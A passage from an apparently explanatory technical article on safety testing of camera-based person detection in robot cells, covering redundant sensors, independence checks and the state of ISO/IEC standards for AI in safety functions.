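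The largest reduction in testing comes from adding a second sensor that works on a different principle, such as a laser scanner next to the camera. If the two miss people independently, each is allowed to miss one person in 2,400, and a test of about 9,000 encounters per sensor with no misses is enough. Independence is hard to achieve, because a person behind a pallet is hidden from both. If the scanner also misses 1% of the people whom the camera misses, the camera is allowed to miss only one person in 60,000, which takes 180,000 encounters without a miss to demonstrate. An engineer can test the independence assumption by collecting encounters that the camera missed and checking them against the scanner's record. If the scanner detected the person in all of 300 such encounters, it misses fewer than 1% of the people whom the camera misses.

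### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes risk factors, methods and processes for using AI inside a safety function. It also covers conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. ISO/IEC plans to set them in a specification, TS 22440, and registered its first part as a project in May 2024. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* says the second part will give guidance on properties, risk factors, methods and architectures. The third part will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

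These descriptions are broad enough to include misses that persist over many frames, but they don't limit how long a miss may last or give a method for testing it. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, so it doesn't apply to a robot cell. For now, the manufacturer of a camera-based stop function has to choose and justify its own limit per encounter.
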